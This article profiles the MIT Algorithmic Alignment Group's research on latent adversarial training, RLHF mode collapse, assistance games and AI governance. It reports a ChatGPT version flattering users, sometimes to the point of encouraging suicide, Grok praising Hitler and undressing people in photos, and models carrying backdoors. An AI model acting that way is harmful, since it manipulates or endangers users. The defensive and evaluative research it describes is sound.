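The Llama-3 runs also perturbed the model's word embeddings, the first stage of its processing, so the latent perturbations may not account for all of the improvement. There is clearer evidence that the combination saves computation. On Llama-2, it matched or outperformed a leading adversarial training method on all but one measure, using less than a seven-hundredth of the computation.

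The improvement was greatest for backdoors. The researchers took five models with known backdoors and trained them without using the triggers. Before this training, one model's answers to triggered prompts scored −12.90 on a separate reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. Standard preference training raised the score to −8.71, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.66.

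They also tried to make models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained each model on two examples, up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the score lost through ordinary unlearning, and 59.9% when the unlearning had included latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training therefore made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it remained. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on which layers the researchers disturbed and by how much.

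A later paper by other researchers, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), used latent adversarial training to study how a model represents refusal internally. The general lesson of the group's own *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) is that evaluators learn more about what a model can do if they test modified versions of it as well as using ordinary prompts.

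### Why preference training narrows a model's answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) traced the other problem, mode collapse, to the penalty that keeps a model close to the original in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and the original model gives both equally often. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy under RLHF gives each answer with probability proportional to its share of support raised to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the 4 to 1 ratio becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

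The penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers, and it penalises cross-entropy, which is high when the original model would have found the new answers unlikely. Slocum and his coauthors gave each job its own setting:

maximise expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

Setting α equal to β gives back ordinary RLHF. In the example, setting α to 1 makes the model's answers match the 80–20 split.

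Developers can already make outputs more varied by raising a model's temperature, which flattens the probabilities for each successive token (a word or part of a word), but at high temperatures the text soon becomes garbled. When the researchers asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, it produced more variety but also strings that were not words. The new objective flattens the probabilities of whole answers, so the best answers remain the most likely. It produced varied stories with much less garbled text.

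The researchers tested their method in chat on a 7-billion-parameter model, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. It offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs of measures. Variety also helped with hard mathematics, where a model can try a problem many times and may need an unusual approach. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method solved as many in 84 attempts as DPO did in 128. DPO was better on easy and medium problems, where its most common approach usually works. The new method also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions a better guide to its accuracy.

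The case for representing minority opinions is weaker in practice than in the theory. With β at 0.1, doubling α to 0.2 still gives the majority's answer in the example 99.9% of the time. Matching the population takes an α of 1, ten times β, but quality falls as α rises, so the researchers got their best results in between. They suggest noise in the data may be one reason. Annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one dataset. Favouring the majority removes errors if much of that disagreement is carelessness, but suppresses minority opinions if it reflects different values, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

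### Testing whose values a model reflects

To check whether a model represents different societies, researchers often give it opinion surveys and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this approach on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Results on one or two cultural dimensions, such as individualism, also predicted the rest poorly, for people as well as models. They then instructed models to answer as someone from a given country. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers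 as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times.

In a case study, Khan and her coauthors re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In the original study, the model had to choose between two options. Khan and her coauthors also found a ranking of countries when they used a scale without a neutral point, but when they added a neutral point, GPT-4o chose it every time. This shows that the ranking depended on how the researchers put the question, though the model may still be biased and have simply learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer.

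*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), by other researchers, found that models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of the scale and differed markedly from the survey data. This result supports the doubts about prompting a model to speak for a culture. Khan and her coauthors recommended that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results, but did not conclude that such tests are worthless.

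### Goals inferred from conversation

In 2025 the group also returned to the assistance game. *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, by Ma, Qu and colleagues, adapted it to assistants built on language models. They revised the paper in 2026 and retitled it *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Hadfield-Menell's AI2050 fellowship partly funded the work.

The original game has one fixed goal, drawn from a set the designer lists beforehand. Ma and her coauthors replaced it with a changing set of goals written as sentences. A person might start with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for a vanilla cake for 12, and only later mention that it must be dairy-free. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. This is simple but crude, because every goal counts equally, whether it is accommodating a dairy allergy or buying a favourite brand of flour.

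Solving such a game exactly is impractical, so the researchers built an approximate method called GOOD. After each round of conversation, a language model proposes sets of goals the person might have, including unstated ones, and drops unlikely sets. In one version, the model then compares the sets in pairs. The likelier set gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points, with separate rules for ties. A set with 6 winning points and 2 losing points has an estimated success rate of 6/8, or 75%. The assistant acts on sets whose scores are high enough and certain enough, and can ask about the others. The goals are written in plain language, so the person can read the goals the assistant has inferred.

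The researchers tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, with language models playing the users and judging most of the results. In each domain, at least one version did as well as or better than assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. This is a lenient standard because they tried several versions. GOOD also scored much higher on whether a reader could trace its actions to its goals, but the scoring penalised the other assistants for not listing goals. In a small check, human evaluators mostly ranked the methods in the same order as the automated judge.

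In a separate test of 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing candidates in pairs found the correct answer every time when it was among the 20 candidates provided, while asking a model directly succeeded in 56% to 63% of cases. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. A language model, rather than the designer, now writes the list of goals, but the assistant can still miss what the person wants if the right goal is not on the list.

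## Governance research and the group in 2026

In 2022, the group began working on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, audits and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. In *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation*, Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proposed a legal default that would give AI developers a reason to look for harms early, disclose them and reduce them.

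### Rewarding disclosure

The idea comes from contract law, which Hadfield-Menell had already drawn on at Berkeley. Default rules fill the gaps in a contract unless the parties agree on something else. Courts often choose the term that most parties would have wanted. A penalty default is instead a term that the better-informed party would dislike, so it has to reveal what it knows to get a better one.

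The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named the idea in 1989. A standard example is the English case Hadley v Baxendale (1854). A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft, and the mill stood idle. The carrier did not owe the lost profits, because the miller had not made clear how much depended on the delivery. A customer with an unusual amount at stake therefore has a reason to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

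An AI developer usually knows more than its customers or a regulator about how its system might fail. But it may prefer not to look too closely, since a record of known risks can count against it in court. A penalty default makes silence expensive. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a harm for which a silent developer would owe $50 million. Silence then costs $5 million on average, so the developer does better to find, disclose and fix the problem if doing so costs $2 million. If the liability is only $10 million, silence costs $1 million on average and the developer does better to keep quiet.

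So the penalty has to be large enough, and the developer has to be able to escape it by disclosing. *AI Regulation*, a law review essay for which Yew was a research assistant, makes the general objection that disclosure rules may require information nobody can collect. In that case, a penalty default is just a charge for releasing the system. Companies may also find ways around the penalty. Yew has since co-written a taxonomy of "avoision" under the EU's AI Act, meaning conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A developer could disclose its minor problems and keep quiet about the serious one, unless somebody outside the company can check.

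According to the programme of AIES (2022), a conference on AI and ethics, Yew and Hadfield-Menell presented the paper in Oxford on 2 August 2022. The same session included a proposal by Deborah Raji and colleagues for a system of third-party audits. Hadfield-Menell's group began working on audits two years later.

### What outsiders can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that the auditor's level of access limits how good an audit can be. At the time, most audits of leading models relied on sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs.

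| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Tests of visible behaviour |
| White-box | Parameters, internal activations and gradients | Stronger attacks, study of the model's internals, retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results | Scrutiny of how the company built the system, and better-aimed tests |

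Gradients show how a small change anywhere in the network would affect the output, so an auditor can search for harmful inputs methodically. Retraining can bring out a dangerous ability that the developer has only taught the model not to display. An auditor with black-box access may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The group's later experiments on tampering with models supported this part of the argument.

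The main objection is security, because a model's parameters can be worth a great deal to a competitor or a hostile state, and someone could steal them from any auditor who holds a copy. Casper and his coauthors answered that auditors can do white-box work without taking a copy away. A company can build an interface that runs the auditors' methods on its own computers, or let them work in a secure room on its premises, and it can require confidentiality by contract. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but the company still runs the equipment, so auditors have to trust that the model they are testing is the one the public uses. The paper also recommended that every audit report state what access the auditors had, which adds almost no security risk.

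Several of Hadfield-Menell's students co-wrote *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a database of 67 AI agents in use at the end of 2024. It covers systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and records each one's components, intended uses and safety practices, based on public sources and correspondence with developers. Documentation was available for 70.1% of the agents and code for 49.3%. Only 13 agents (19.4%) had a published safety policy, and developers reported outside safety evaluations for fewer than 10%.

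A missing entry in such a database does not prove that nobody tested the agent. The first edition also included university projects, which may have lowered the percentages because academics have little reason to write a formal safety policy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this second problem because it covers 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. University prototypes can't explain the missing information in this later edition, but the two editions cover different samples, so they do not show whether disclosure is improving.

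### Regulating before the evidence is complete

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, the AI researcher David Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that it can be self-defeating for governments to wait for solid evidence of harm before regulating AI, as companies and some researchers have urged. Companies hold much of the evidence. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, so a high standard of proof makes regulators systematically more likely to neglect gradual or unprecedented ones. They compared the situation to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when industries called for more research to delay regulation.

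The paper proposes that regulation should first aim to produce information. It lists 15 goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States all had substantial room to do more. Curtis (2024) made a related argument about the courts in *Documentation as a Tool for Algorithmic Accountability*, a thesis from MIT's technology and policy programme whose catalogue record also names Hadfield-Menell. The thesis argued that documenting how a system behaves once it is in use is the way to make civil liability for AI workable.

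The case for waiting to regulate is serious. Early rules may aim at the wrong risk, cost small companies more than large ones, and stay in force long after the technology has changed. The paper's historical comparison is also selective, since it uses tobacco and fossil fuels, where the warnings turned out to be right. Its argument is strongest for the measures it lists. Requiring a company to report an accident is a small burden if the danger proves imaginary, and the reports help settle whether the danger is real. The argument is much weaker for blocking a product, where a mistake is expensive and somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

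The two camps agree more than the title suggests. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who had called for science- and evidence-based AI policy in 2024, also wanted more transparency from developers. Bommasani later joined Casper and Hadfield-Menell in coauthoring the group's paper on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

### Models that anyone can change

Audits and disclosure rules depend on a company being in charge of the system. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards and run the result on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) sets out 16 unsolved problems in training data, training algorithms, evaluation, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. Open release also has safety benefits, because independent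 researchers can examine the model without asking permission. The paper argues that developers who want those benefits should be open about their methods and test results as well as their weights.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can eventually retrain it to do whatever they like, but some safeguards last longer than others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering therefore makes misuse slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

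Withholding the weights has limits too, as Casper explained in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. In April 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 with filtered training data, checks on prompts and outputs, and a policy of banning abusive accounts. Casper has looked for a community that regularly used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but has never found one. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out four months later. Its training images came from the internet and included a good deal of pornography. People built many tools for making nonconsensual sexual images on it and its successors. The group's *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in video, where a few poorly safeguarded open-weight models had become the main tools for making sexual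 deepfakes.

Casper concludes from this history that governments should assume any dangerous capability will eventually reach somebody, and should try to make incidents rarer and easier to survive. He compares the task to policing, which never ends crime. The argument is persuasive for image generators, which were cheap to copy. It applies less clearly to models that only a handful of companies can afford to train, where a delay of a year or two might be very valuable.

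### Counting the papers

The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list offers a rough test of whether the group has moved towards governance. It has 31 papers from 2022 to 2025 and none from 2026. The count below treats a paper as law or policy if its title and venue suggest it is mainly about regulation, legal liability, audits, disclosure or the conduct of companies.

| Year | Papers | Law or policy | Without borderline cases | Casper an author |
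|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 7 | 20 |

The two borderline cases are the paper on open-weight models, which is largely technical, and a 2023 study of how well image generators imitate living artists. That study used machine-learning tests but appeared at a workshop on AI and law because it bears on copyright.

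Law and policy papers made up 4 of 17 papers (24%) in the first two years and 5 of 14 (36%) in the next two. Without the borderline cases, the shares are 18% and 29%. These numbers are so small that two papers more or less would change the comparison, and the share fell in 2024 before it jumped in 2025. The list also leaves out theses such as Curtis's. It supports only the modest claim that the group worked on governance from its first year and that this work made up a larger part of its output in 2025.

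Yew co-wrote all four of the law and policy papers from 2022 and 2023, which dealt with legal questions such as liability, copyright, and what policy can do about the interfaces of recommendation platforms. Casper co-wrote all five from 2024 and 2025, which are about access to models, safety information and misuse, and draw heavily on his technical research. He told Shapira that in 2022 and 2023 he had begun to think that poor governance was holding AI safety back more than a lack of technical tools. So the growth in policy work after 2023 owes much to a change of mind by one student, Casper, who has now left the group.

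### Casper's case against aligning superintelligence

Casper finished his PhD in 2026, with a thesis on using tampering attacks to test and protect models. He then moved to the Harvard Kennedy School and is also affiliated with Harvard's engineering school. Before moving to Harvard, he was a resident researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute. About half his work is still technical. He told Shapira that he might leave technical research altogether if researchers could make open-weight models ten times as resistant to tampering.

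Casper also said he would like to halt research on getting superintelligent systems, those smarter than people, to do what their creators want. He named three research programmes he would stop: superalignment, the general effort to align such systems; scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise systems too capable for people to check directly; and automated alignment research, which has AI do the research. This is an unusual position for someone with a doctorate from an alignment group. Casper puts the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 5% to 10% and supports slowing AI development. But among powerful optimisers, he worries most about the companies and countries that control AI.

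His first reason is that alignment helps only when the developer is careful and means well. He pointed to three failures from 2025 and early 2026: a version of ChatGPT flattered its users, sometimes to the point of encouraging suicide; xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler; and Grok undressed people in photographs on request. He said that researchers had understood the underlying problems by the end of 2023 and that the companies could have prevented all three failures. He expects 10 to 100 catastrophes from carelessness or malice for every one that surprises a responsible developer. Alignment research also gives companies a respectable reason to keep building, because they can present the danger as a technical problem they are working on.

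The reason Casper considers most important is the Jevons paradox, an idea from economics. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase coal use, because cheaper power encouraged people to use more of it. Casper thinks safety works the same way. If alignment research halves the risk of each deployment but companies respond by deploying three times as many systems, the total risk rises by half.

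Casper did not measure whether they do respond that strongly. His argument could also count against some of his own research. He exempted work that removes dangerous capabilities because it produces systems that know less in certain areas, whereas alignment makes a very capable system obedient. That difference is real, but a company that could reliably remove dangerous knowledge might also release more open-weight models. Shapira's disagreement was more basic. He doubts that people would get a second chance after a mistake with a superintelligent system, while Casper thinks there is more room for error and that careful developers can already make systems safe enough.

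### Whose goals the system serves

Hadfield-Menell had raised part of this problem before the group existed. In June 2021 Filan asked him how his own research could do harm. He answered that effective alignment is "a recipe for some pretty bad situations" where power is already concentrated. Aligning a system with a single person lets that person get more of what they want, and he thought value alignment was about as dual-use as a technology could be. If Facebook became good at aligning its systems with itself, he said as an example, but society did not become good at aligning Facebook, the public could end up worse off. With more advanced systems, he thought it might be fundamentally immoral for one individual to gain undue influence over the future of the world.

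Hadfield-Menell and Casper agree that a system which faithfully serves its owner can be dangerous because of who the owner is, but they differ on the remedy. Hadfield-Menell suggested developing alignment methods that could serve only a group, not an individual, though he admitted that the idea was a little vague. Casper wants to stop the research and use taxes, liability and regulation to limit what the owners can do.

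Hadfield-Menell's remedy requires an alignment method that cannot be made to serve a single owner, and nobody in the group has built one yet. In an assistance game, the robot learns the goal of whichever person the designer puts in the human's place. RLHF uses whatever judgments the developer chooses to collect, whether from a cross-section of the public or from the company's own managers. The new method would have to make it impossible to substitute one owner's goals or judgments for the public's, and an owner with access to the parameters could try to train that restriction away. Casper's remedy depends on governments restraining companies that he thinks they have so far failed to restrain. It also would not affect most of the group's research, because he objects to aligning systems smarter than people. An assistant that learns to buy dairy-free cake ingredients is not such a system, although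 the methods used to build it might carry over to one.

Hadfield-Menell joined MIT as an assistant professor in 2021 and was an associate professor by July 2026. On his web page, he divides the group's research into three parts: studying and testing what happens inside current models, making learning from human feedback more reliable, and working out how groups of agents and social institutions can oversee AI. The work on contracts between selfish agents and the governance papers belong to the third part. He is still recruiting doctoral students.
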